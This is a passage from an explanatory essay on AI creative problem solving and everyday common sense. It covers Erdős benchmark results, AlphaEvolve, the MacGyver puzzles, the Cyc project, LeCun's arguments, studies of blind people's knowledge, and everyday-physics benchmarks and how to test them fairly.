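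The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. For example, the games in ARC-AGI-3 are new to the AI that plays them, but people had already solved them all. She also described three ways of getting new ideas. People can combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. They can explore a style or theory whose rules are settled, as a composer does when writing another fugue. Or they can transform the rules, so that ideas that made no sense before become possible. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and got new geometries.

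### Open problems that a computer can mark

Mathematics is a good place to look for creative problem solving because a computer can check a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them as the most interesting and difficult of 652 unsolved Erdős problems, and required that a human's solution to each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

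Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers offline. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, Astra solved three more. Finding those five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing across all attempts. The cost matters because even a system that guesses poorly will eventually find a correct solution if a perfect checker tests every guess.

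One of the five settles a conjecture from 1962 by Erdős and Vera Sós. Suppose that *n* people are at a party and *m* pairs of them shake hands. A *tree* is a connected pattern of links without loops. The conjecture is that if *m* is greater than (*k* − 2)*n*/2, the handshakes contain every possible tree on *k* people, for any *k* up to *n*. This is obvious when *k* is 3, because with more than *n*/2 handshakes, somebody must have shaken at least two hands. For larger *k*, mathematicians had proved only special cases.

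Astra's proof lines up the people in every possible order and counts, for each order, how many of the others shook hands with the first person. The total over all orders is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!, where the exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers up to that one. The main step shows that if some tree on *k* people is missing, the total can't exceed (*k* − 2)*n*!. Therefore

$$2m(n-1)! \le (k-2)\,n! \quad\text{and so}\quad m \le \frac{(k-2)\,n}{2}$$

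Any party with more handshakes than this must contain every tree. The proof only involves counting, so the solver doesn't need to know what a handshake feels like.

Astra also solved what was probably the oldest open Erdős problem, from 1931. The problem is to find how small the largest member of a set of *n* whole numbers can be if no two subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup> as one likes. This solution cost $405, so it doesn't count towards the benchmark score.

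The scores may understate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, about distances between points in a plane, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

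### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each group answered one problem, the model solved about 9% of them, but OpenAI hasn't published the problems the model failed to solve.

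The day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

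The results that overlap with Bloom's list are the most informative because he chose those problems in advance for their difficulty. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them by this release; all 68 had been open two months earlier.

Even when a computer confirms that a Lean proof is valid, the proof establishes only the exact statement written in Lean, and people still have to decide whether that is what they wanted to know. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI's October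 claim about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is more doubtful. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the Lean code proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes.

### AlphaEvolve and problems with a score

Many practical problems need a better method rather than a proof. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, looks for such methods by trial and error. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. Gemini models propose changes to the first program, and the system runs and scores each new version, then builds on the best ones.

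DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 when applied in two stages. DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

AlphaEvolve also improved the way Google assigns jobs to computers in its data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It didn't need to know what a server looks like, because engineers had built their knowledge of data centres into a simulator that could score each proposal. If the simulator had left something out, AlphaEvolve could have found a method that scored well but failed in practice.

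### Improvising with objects

Problems with household objects rarely come with a simulator. *MacGyver: Are Large Language Models Creative Problem Solvers?* (Tian et al., 2023) presents more than 1,600 such problems and takes its name from a television hero who escapes danger with improvised tools. Each problem describes a situation and a few available objects, and a good solution usually involves using one of them in an unusual way. Some problems have no solution.

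In an invented problem of the same kind, a brass key has fallen into a gap 3 cm wide and 60 cm deep behind a wardrobe fixed to the wall. Someone has to get it out using only a fridge magnet, a shoelace, a 30 cm plastic ruler, a stick of chewing gum and a wire coat hanger.

| Object | What the solver has to know |
|---|---|
| Fridge magnet | It doesn't attract brass |
| Shoelace | It can pull but not push |
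| Plastic ruler | It's too short, and too stiff to bend into a hook |
| Chewing gum | It becomes sticky when chewed, but sticks badly to dust |
| Coat hanger | It bends by hand, keeps its new shape, and is long enough once straightened |

The best plan is to straighten the hanger, bend a small hook at one end and lift the key by its hole. The hook has to be narrow enough for the gap, and the wire thin enough for the hole. Lowering the magnet on the shoelace would fail because the key is brass, though the plan sounds just as clever and would work with a steel key. Someone could learn from a book that magnets don't attract brass. Writers are less likely to mention that nobody can push with a shoelace, because readers already know it.

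Tian and colleagues compared people with language models, including GPT-4. People did well on familiar problems and badly on those that needed specialist knowledge. The models attempted a wider range of problems but often proposed physically impossible actions. They did better when the researchers had them check that each step was feasible, or think broadly about what the objects could do before choosing a plan. This suggests that the models had some of the knowledge they needed but failed to use it. The models date from 2023, so their error rates don't indicate how current models would perform.

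The dataset also doesn't fully test creative problem solving as defined above. Many people have used a coat hanger to retrieve a key, for example, so the solution only has to be new to the solver. Human judges read each solution and used their own everyday knowledge to decide whether it would work, so a plan they approved could still fail when tried.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

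Two studies by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford show how much difference trying an idea can make. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 49 researchers each wrote an idea for a study of language models, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. Other researchers rated the ideas without knowing where they came from. The AI's ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the researchers' ideas. The AI's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could have been due to chance. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the AI generated on a topic were distinct.

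The second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either a person or the AI. The researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper on it. When reviewers rated these papers, the overall score of the AI's ideas fell by nearly two points from the rating of the ideas alone, while that of the human ideas fell by less than one. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. With only 43 projects, the study is better evidence that the AI's ideas were overrated before they were carried out than that the human ideas were better.

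None of these ideas involved household objects or took everyday perceptual knowledge to judge. Expert readers still misjudged them, because whether a method works depends on details that emerge only when someone builds it. A company's strategy is also hard to judge before someone carries it out, and testing one can take years. The AI systems in these studies are old, so current models may well propose better ideas, but reviewers who only read the ideas could still misjudge them.

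### The dispute over an enzyme

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had discovered an unknown enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme, and chose 20 for closer study. One agent noticed short repeated pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for a known enzyme and an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, human scientists carried out all the laboratory experiments, and nobody yet knows what the system does.

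Days later, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, *The Irish Times*, 2026, reprinted from *The New York Times*).

The match alone doesn't show that Claude used the team's work. Anyone who examines the same viral DNA can find the same repeats, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. To settle this, someone would have to check whether the Copenhagen conversations were in the model's training data or otherwise available to the agents. But if the Copenhagen account is accurate, people already knew about the system, so it was at most new to Claude.

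The finding is also a poor example of solving a problem without a known method. Biologists discovered CRISPR itself by noticing an odd repeat in bacterial DNA, and searching for similar oddities is a familiar approach. The agents searched much faster than people could, which is valuable whether or not the search was creative. OpenAI faces a similar dispute over Navier–Stokes, where two mathematicians who had been working on the problem allege that the company accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

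### Where everyday knowledge limits creativity

Everyday perceptual knowledge can help in thinking of possible answers and in rejecting those that won't work. The handshake proof didn't require it for either. GPT-6 Astra's success shows that an AI needs no body of its own to extend human mathematics. It doesn't show that mathematics could have developed without perception, because GPT-6 Astra learned from mathematics written by people who could see and draw.

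Someone retrieving the key needs everyday knowledge both to think of a plan and to judge whether it will work. Other people or machines can take over the judging, because a person, a robot or a good simulator can try a plan and report what happened. Thinking of the plan is harder to hand over. An assistant that doesn't know that a coat hanger bends may never suggest bending it, and testing only helps with ideas that somebody has proposed. The assistant could still find the idea by listing many possible uses for each object and having somebody test them, as long as failures do little harm. That wouldn't work in the hospital's trial, where a failure would harm patients.

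### Whether recombining known ideas is creative

Some people deny that these systems are creative, arguing that they only recombine what others have discovered, and some evidence supports this view. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that a small change everyone had missed may solve even famous problems. Experts told Scientific American that, among ten results OpenAI announced in August 2026, two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

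In Boden's account, however, combining familiar ideas is one form of creativity, and much of human mathematics consists of it. A recombination can also be very hard to find. Specialists knew the existing techniques and had tried for decades to prove the Erdős–Sós conjecture, so if its proof is a recombination, they all missed it. Mathematicians have also begun to credit AI with substantial research contributions, and did so in 6% of the mathematics preprints posted in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

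The objection is stronger as a prediction. Some problems may be solvable only with a new concept, which would require what Boden called transformation, and none of the results above is a clear example of that. Astra's failures are consistent with an inability to form new concepts, but a limited budget could also explain them. OpenAI's release solved several more of the same problems within weeks, so one model's failure is poor evidence that a problem needs a new concept.

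Mathematicians also value good questions, and a benchmark of existing problems can't test whether a system can ask them. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, finds that working out what to prove is often much harder than proving it. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions in the 722 manuscripts, and suggested that the company's model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

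## How much everyday knowledge a system can have without senses

An assistant that has never handled a coat hanger can still learn that hangers bend if somebody tells it. For decades, the most ambitious plan for giving computers everyday knowledge was to tell them all of it, one fact at a time. Language models have since learned much of this knowledge from ordinary writing, and researchers disagree about how much that writing leaves out.

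### Writing down what everybody knows

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that looked for new rules of thumb and added them to its own stock. Eventually it stopped finding useful ones. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), Lenat attributed this to the program's lack of knowledge. He argued that people learn things close to what they already know, so a program that knows almost nothing learns slowly. Even the largest learning programs, he wrote, knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows.

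Lenat saw two remedies. Researchers could build a machine with human instincts and a suitable body, then let it play, bump into walls and go to kindergarten. Or they could write down the tens of millions of things that a newspaper writer assumes every reader knows. He chose the second and started the Cyc project in 1984.

Lenat (1995) gives an example of why a computer would need such facts. Japanese has different words for hot and cold water, so a program translating "She poured water into the teacup" into Japanese must know that people make tea with hot water. Language models now routinely settle such questions after learning only from how words occur together, which Lenat reasonably thought impossible in 1995.

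Cyc stores its facts in formal logic, and a program called an inference engine works out what follows from them. Given that uncovered things outdoors get wet when it rains, that a chair is outdoors and uncovered, and that it is raining, the engine concludes that the chair is getting wet. Anyone can inspect each step. But most everyday facts have exceptions, and somebody has to write those down too. For example, a full cup of coffee spills when someone tilts it, unless the cup has a lid or the coffee has frozen.

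In 1989 Cyc had about half a million entries. Lenat expected it to have a hundred times as many by the end of 1994, when it would begin to learn mostly by itself from online texts. About 12 years after that date, Lenat said in *Computers versus Common Sense* that Cyc was finally complete enough to take over more of the knowledge acquisition. By then the project had taken about a thousand person-years. The breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. According to Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the system eventually reached around 30 million assertions, after 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million in spending, or nearly $7 per assertion.

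### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Cyc

The economist Robin Hanson defended Cyc in *I Heart Cyc* (December 2008), after the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had remarked that Lenat was wasting his life on it. Hanson thought Lenat had learned the right lesson from Eurisko, that AI researchers overrate clever designs and underrate knowledge. He admitted that Cyc contained only a small fraction of common sense, but said no other source came close to its size, scope and integration. He argued that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's knowledge.

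Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. As a test, he proposed replacing every English name inside a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well. Cyc might still be able to count and check simple logic, but he thought everything else in it had meaning only for the people reading the labels. He also pointed out that people can train a chimpanzee, whose brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc, to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in order, but they can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France.

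Hanson thought the test was bad. He argued that a person couldn't hold a conversation either if every word she spoke or heard were replaced with a random symbol, though she would know as much as before. He added that computers already do many things chimpanzees can't, and that answering encyclopedia questions might be a good ability to build first.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc's prospects, since the leading language models didn't need its database. Hanson had also expected that it would be feasible for programs to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing, but the opposite happened. By 2011 he acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind.

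Lenat's diagnosis has held up better than his solution, because language models became useful by absorbing an enormous amount of content, much of it commonplace. Content was not the only bottleneck, though, since they also needed a good learning method and far more computing power.

Yudkowsky's test also looks less decisive now. A language model receives each word, or piece of a word, as an arbitrary number. If its developers shuffled those numbers before training, the model would learn just as well, and users would only need a new table matching numbers to words to read its output. The model learns how the symbols relate to one another. If a collection of text is large enough, very few worlds would fit all those relations, so a model that has learned them has learned a good deal about our world. Cyc had far fewer relations, and people had to add most of them.

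Lenat still thought that language models needed what Cyc had. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) describe a conversation in which ChatGPT said that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, then claimed there was no way to know whether he dies during it. ChatGPT also gave a wrong answer about whether skateboard wheels that aren't round would work as well as round ones. Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine a language model's fluency with Cyc's reasoning, which people could check. They didn't require the system to have a body, because they thought many applications need little or no perception or movement.

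Few people have taken up the proposal. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which shares Lenat's aims, describes Cyc's reception outside his company as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed. Some specialists still admire Cyc. One researcher quoted in Marcus's *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* (2023) said his group had used Cyc's way of representing knowledge for decades, and Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues want to build a successor, as they explain in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025). A successor might help people check an assistant's reasoning, but an assistant can now learn everyday facts, such as that cups spill, without one.

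### The case that text isn't enough

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that common sense comes mostly from watching the world, and that no AI system had as much of it as a house cat. He said that babies can hardly act in their first months but learn an enormous amount by observation. This gives them a *world model*, an internal representation that lets them predict the results of an action. A teenager learning to drive beside a cliff knows what will happen if she turns the wheel towards it. A program that learned purely by trial and error would have to go over the cliff thousands of times to find out.

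Later in the same interview, LeCun gave an example that became famous. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves with it. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never know it. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner noted that a year after the interview, GPT-4 could easily reason about such things. GPT-4 had also learned from images, so its success doesn't prove that text alone is enough. But the claim that text leaves such facts out looks wrong, because models can work them out from sentences about trolleys, trays, trains and earthquakes.

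LeCun later put numbers on the argument. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimates that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second. A four-year-old has been awake for around 16,000 hours, so the total is

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600\ \text{s} \times 2\times10^{7}\ \text{bytes/s} \approx 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

A language model's training text came to about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes. A person would need 170,000 years to read that much, but the child has seen 50 times as much data. LeCun concluded that people learn most of what they know by observing and interacting with the world.

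The calculation depends heavily on the rate. In later talks LeCun used about 2 megabytes per second, which reduces the child's lead from fiftyfold to about sixfold. Bytes are also a poor measure of knowledge. Someone who looks at a wall for an hour receives billions of bytes and learns nothing new after the first second, while one written sentence can sum up thousands of observations. A child born blind receives almost none of this data, yet grows up with common sense. If touch and hearing make up for it, as LeCun could reply, then common sense can't depend on the number of bytes received through the eye.

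Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the brain research company Numenta, thinks that watching isn't enough either. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021) he proposes that the outer layer of the human brain contains about 150,000 small units, called columns, and that each learns models of objects through movement. For example, when someone touches a coffee cup in the dark with one finger, a column combines what the finger feels with the finger's location on the cup. As the finger moves, the column predicts what it will feel next and corrects its model when the prediction is wrong. A person can identify the cup faster with several fingers because the brain combines the predictions of several columns about what the object is.

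A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein gives Hawkins some support. They raised kittens in pairs. One kitten walked around a small arena while the other rode in a basket that moved with it, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards the kittens that had walked could place their paws and avoid an apparent drop, but the passengers could not until they had moved about freely for some time. So for some abilities, a learner has to see the results of its own movements. However, the passengers lacked a skill in guiding their bodies, which a text-only chief executive would not need because it has no body.

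Hawkins allows that the movement can be virtual, such as following links between web pages. By that standard, an agent that edits a program and reruns it is already learning through movement. But this teaches it about programs, and it would have to act on real or simulated cups to learn about them.

### What people leave unsaid

LeCun's claim about the table is an extreme version of a real difficulty called *reporting bias*. People seldom write down what is obvious, so how often something appears in text is a bad guide to how often it occurs in the world. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described the problem in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). In a very large collection of web text, the word "murdered" appeared about seven times as often as "blinked". If a program used those counts to estimate how often each event happens, it would rank murder as more common than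 blinking.

The bias also affects ordinary objects. *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (2023) points out that the most basic facts about tools and household items often go unsaid online. Cory Paik and colleagues measured the effect for colour in *The World of an Octopus* (2021). They compared the colours people said common objects usually have with the colours language models associated with those objects. The models' answers were closer to how often the colours appear in text than to what people reported. Writers mention a banana's colour, for example, mainly when it is green or brown. Models that had also learned from images were less prone to this error.

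But a fact that people rarely write down may still appear many times in a large training set. If one sentence in every billion bytes mentioned that full cups spill, 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes of training data would contain 20,000 such sentences. People state obvious facts in children's books, safety notices, accident reports and physics exercises, and they also imply them. A novelist who describes a waiter crossing a room slowly with a full tray assumes that the drinks would spill if he hurried. Learning this helps a model predict such passages.

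Learning from text works less well for things that are hard to put into words, such as how firmly to hold a ripe tomato. It also works badly for unusual combinations. A model may have read a lot about light bulbs and about holding water, but nothing about holding water in a light bulb. It then has to infer the answer, as people do when they lack experience.

### What people born blind know about appearances

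People born blind show how much a person can learn about sight from language and inference. The philosopher John Locke thought they could memorise which things are which colour but could never understand colour. Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has tested this in detail and found almost the reverse.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny asked 20 adults blind from birth to sort and rank animals by how they look. The blind participants largely agreed with sighted people about animals' size, height, shape and skin texture, but much less about colour.

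This is surprising because sighted people find colour the easiest of these features to describe. If blind people mostly remembered what others had told them, they should have known colour best. The pattern of disagreements suggests that they inferred much of what they knew from the kind of animal and where it lives. For example, they tended to think that a bat has a texture like other mammals but a shape like a bird. Inference works well for shape and texture, which tend to go with an animal's way of life, but nobody can infer from an elephant's way of life that it is grey.

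*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) distinguished knowing what colour things are from understanding why. Blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are probably the same colour, and that two cars may well not be. They gave similar explanations: bananas have their colour by nature, stop signs must be recognisable, and a car's colour doesn't affect what it does. Both groups also reasoned the same way about invented objects they could not have heard of. Language had therefore given the blind participants a shared understanding of causes more reliably than the individual facts.

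Like the blind chief executive, the participants still had their other senses. But colour is a strong test case, because only sight detects it.

Language models probably have the opposite strengths to the blind participants. A model is trained on more sentences about bananas than a person could hear in many lifetimes, so it has little trouble with arbitrary facts such as their colour. It is more likely to struggle with inferences about unfamiliar cases, which the blind participants made well. A test of only familiar facts will therefore overestimate what a model understands.

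### What models have learned about the senses

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Raja Marjieh and colleagues tested how much sensory information language contains. They gave GPT models written descriptions of pairs of colours, musical pitches, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and instrument sounds, and asked how similar the two items in each pair were. For colours, they used the numerical codes that web designers use. In all six areas, the models' ratings correlated with those of people who had seen, heard or tasted the real things.

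The ratings matched structures that psychologists had found in people. When the researchers placed colours rated as similar close together, they got the colour wheel. Musical notes formed a spiral, because a note resembles both its immediate neighbours and the same note an octave higher. GPT-4 did about equally well whether it saw colours or only read their codes. But people often write about colour codes and musical intervals, so these may be the easiest sensory facts to learn from text.

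*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, by Qihui Xu and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), covers a much wider range. The researchers used existing ratings of about 4,400 words, in which people had judged how pleasant or familiar each thing is, how strongly they experience it through each sense, and how much they use their hands, mouth, legs or other body parts to deal with it. Models from OpenAI and Google then rated the same words.

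The models came closest to people on features that don't involve the senses or the body, were further off on sensory features, and were furthest off on movement. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual features than those that had learned only from text, but images would presumably help less with touch and movement.

These ratings measure experience rather than the ability to predict what will happen. A model may wrongly rate how strongly people associate pasta with their mouths and still give the correct boiling time. The study is good evidence that text-only models don't organise concepts as people do, and so lack part of human-like world knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that they would make mistakes about physical events.

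Models may learn about physical events better from video than from still pictures. Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, reported in February 2025 that V-JEPA, a model trained to predict missing parts of videos, told physically possible events from impossible ones 98% of the time on one test. Its prediction error was larger when something impossible happened, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. A version trained on one week of video also did better than chance, while multimodal language models scored close to chance on the same kind of test. This supports LeCun's view that watching is a good way to learn such things, but not his view that text can't teach them.

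### Everyday questions that models got wrong

Critics have collected models' mistakes about everyday things for years, and newer models have repeatedly stopped making them. *My Bet*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Gary Marcus's January 2020 list of such mistakes. In one, GPT-2 continued a story about putting two trophies on a table and adding another by saying the total was five. Later models avoided most of the errors on the list, critics found harder questions, and the cycle began again. According to *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Marcus replied that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly but still had the same underlying problem.

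Two researchers tested language models on unusual uses of everyday objects. According to The Decoder's *Why ChatGPT and other language AIs don't know what they're saying* (2023), GPT-3 chose a stone over a paper map for fanning the coals of a barbecue, and a hairpin over a warm thermos for smoothing a wrinkled skirt. GPT-4 did better, but The Conversation's *It takes a body to understand the world* reports that it chose a cup over a light bulb for holding water when both had the bottom cut off, although only the bulb, turned upside down, would hold any. The article compares learning from images to learning about the world from television, which is easier than learning from the radio but still doesn't let the learner handle things.

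In February 2026 a simpler question spread online. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? Many models recommended walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there too. The software company Opper put the question to 53 models, and 42 of them answered "walk". When Opper asked each model ten times, only five got it right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten.

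Opper also had a survey company ask 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5% said "drive". GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average respondent, although people answering a quick online survey may not think very hard.

The models almost certainly had the facts they needed, since any of them could have explained what a car wash is for. Heejin Jo (2026) found that a Claude model that always failed the question got it right 85% of the time when it was told to spell out the situation and the task first. The error came from following the familiar pattern that short distances call for walking. The hospital assistant's answer about the coffee cup may have a similar cause. A half-full cup can tilt about halfway over before it spills, so the assistant may have answered a more common question than the one the nurse asked.

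### How models compare with people

Larger tests are less anecdotal, but many of the published results are old. The earliest test in the table below is PIQA, which Yonatan Bisk and colleagues released in 2019. Each question describes a task involving ordinary objects, such as separating an egg yolk using a water bottle, and gives two methods to choose from. SimpleBench, by the maker of the YouTube channel AI Explained, consists of trick questions in which irrelevant details hide an obvious fact. One involves a lot of arithmetic about ice cubes being added to a hot frying pan, where they melt.

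The other two tests use video. VSI-Bench, by Jihan Yang and colleagues, gives a model a recording of a walk through a building and asks it questions about distances, sizes and directions. IntPhys 2, by Florian Bordes and colleagues, uses realistic computer-generated scenes to test whether a model can tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object passing through a wall.

| Test | What it covers | People | Models |
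|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Using everyday objects, in text | 95% (2019) | About 77% (best model, 2019) |
| SimpleBench | Trick everyday questions, in text | 83.7% (nine people, 2024) | 41.7% (o1-preview, 2024); 76.4% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) |
| VSI-Bench | Space and distance, in video | 79% (2024) | 45% (Gemini 1.5 Pro, December 2024); 67.5% (Cambrian-S, November 2025) |
| IntPhys 2 | Possible and impossible events, in video | Nearly 100% (2025) | Mostly around 50%, the level of guessing (June 2025) |
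| Car wash question | One trick question, in text | 71.5% (10,000 people, February 2026) | 5 of 53 models right in all ten attempts (February 2026) |

All of these results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so they can't show how large the gap is now, but they do suggest where it has been largest. By late 2025 the best models were close to people on written trick questions, whereas in mid-2025 most models still scored near chance on impossible events in video. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if models learn everyday facts fairly well from text but learn little from it about tracking objects as they move.

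The improvement on VSI-Bench is hard to interpret. Cambrian-S is a small model trained on a large set of spatial questions about videos, so it may have learned the style of the test along with some spatial understanding. Ellis Brown and colleagues (2025) found that models could answer many VSI-Bench questions without the video, by using regularities such as the usual sizes of rooms and furniture. Estimating a fridge's height this way is reasonable, but it doesn't involve spatial perception.

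The human average on SimpleBench is also imprecise because it comes from only nine people. A gap of seven percentage points between them and a model could easily be due to who took part.

### How to run such a test fairly

A hospital that wants to know what its assistant understands about cups should ask the nurse's question more than once and avoid questions that have become famous. After February 2026, for example, a correct answer to the car wash question could mean that the model understands the errand or that its training data included articles about the question.

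New questions are easy to write when a formula supplies the answers. Take a straight-sided cup of height *H* and radius *R*, filled to a depth *d* that is at least half its height. When someone tilts it slowly by an angle θ, the coffee rises by *R* tan θ on the lower side, so it reaches the rim when

$$\tan\theta = \frac{H-d}{R}$$

If a cup is 9 cm tall with a radius of 4 cm, coffee 8 cm deep spills when the cup is tilted about 14 degrees. Coffee 4.5 cm deep stays in until about 48 degrees, and a cup filled to the brim spills at once. The tester can change the measurements, replace the cup with a bucket or a fish tank, and ask which of two vessels will spill first. A model can solve these problems with school geometry, without ever having tilted a cup. A tester who wants to test quick everyday judgement should therefore leave out the numbers and describe the vessels in ordinary words.

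Some questions should have the opposite of the usual answer. If the person wants to buy an air freshener at the car wash 50 metres away, walking is sensible, and a model that has only learned to say "drive" will get this wrong. LeCun's example can also be reversed, because a phone stays with the table only if friction can accelerate it as quickly as the table accelerates. A sharp enough jerk will leave the phone behind, as when a magician pulls a tablecloth out from under the plates.

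The wording of the questions should also vary. Asking whether to walk or drive suggests that both are reasonable, whereas asking for a plan for the trip doesn't. If a model answers correctly only when a question warns it to think about the physical situation, it has the knowledge but doesn't reliably use it. This matters to an employer because real work rarely comes with such warnings.

Testers need to repeat questions because a model can give different answers to the same one. A model that is right 70% of the time will usually pass a single trial, but has only about a 3% chance of getting ten out of ten. Even ten correct answers in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an error rate as high as 26%. To show at the same confidence level that the error rate on a question is below 5%, a tester needs 59 correct answers in a row. Repeating one question only measures the model's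 reliability on that question, so a broad test needs many different questions, each asked several times.

People should answer the same questions in the same wording, with enough time and some reason to try. The tester should record the date, the exact model and its settings, and whether it could use tools. The test measures what the model knows if tools are off, and whether the assistant can get the right answer by any means if they are on. If the questions come with pictures or video, the tester should run some trials without them, since a model that scores just as well without them isn't using them.

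## How to judge whether missing knowledge matters for the job

A fair test can show that a system doesn't understand cups, but not whether this matters for its job. That depends on what knowledge the work uses and whether something else can make up for the gap. A theorem about agents and an argument about how anyone learns to run a company both narrow the question, but answering it for a particular job requires examining that job.

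### A theorem about what capable agents must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent that reliably achieves long and varied goals must have learned a world model, even if nobody designed it to. Under those assumptions, such an agent can't do without a model in the way the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991). Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that a robot which keeps sensing its surroundings and reacting to them needs no internal picture of them.

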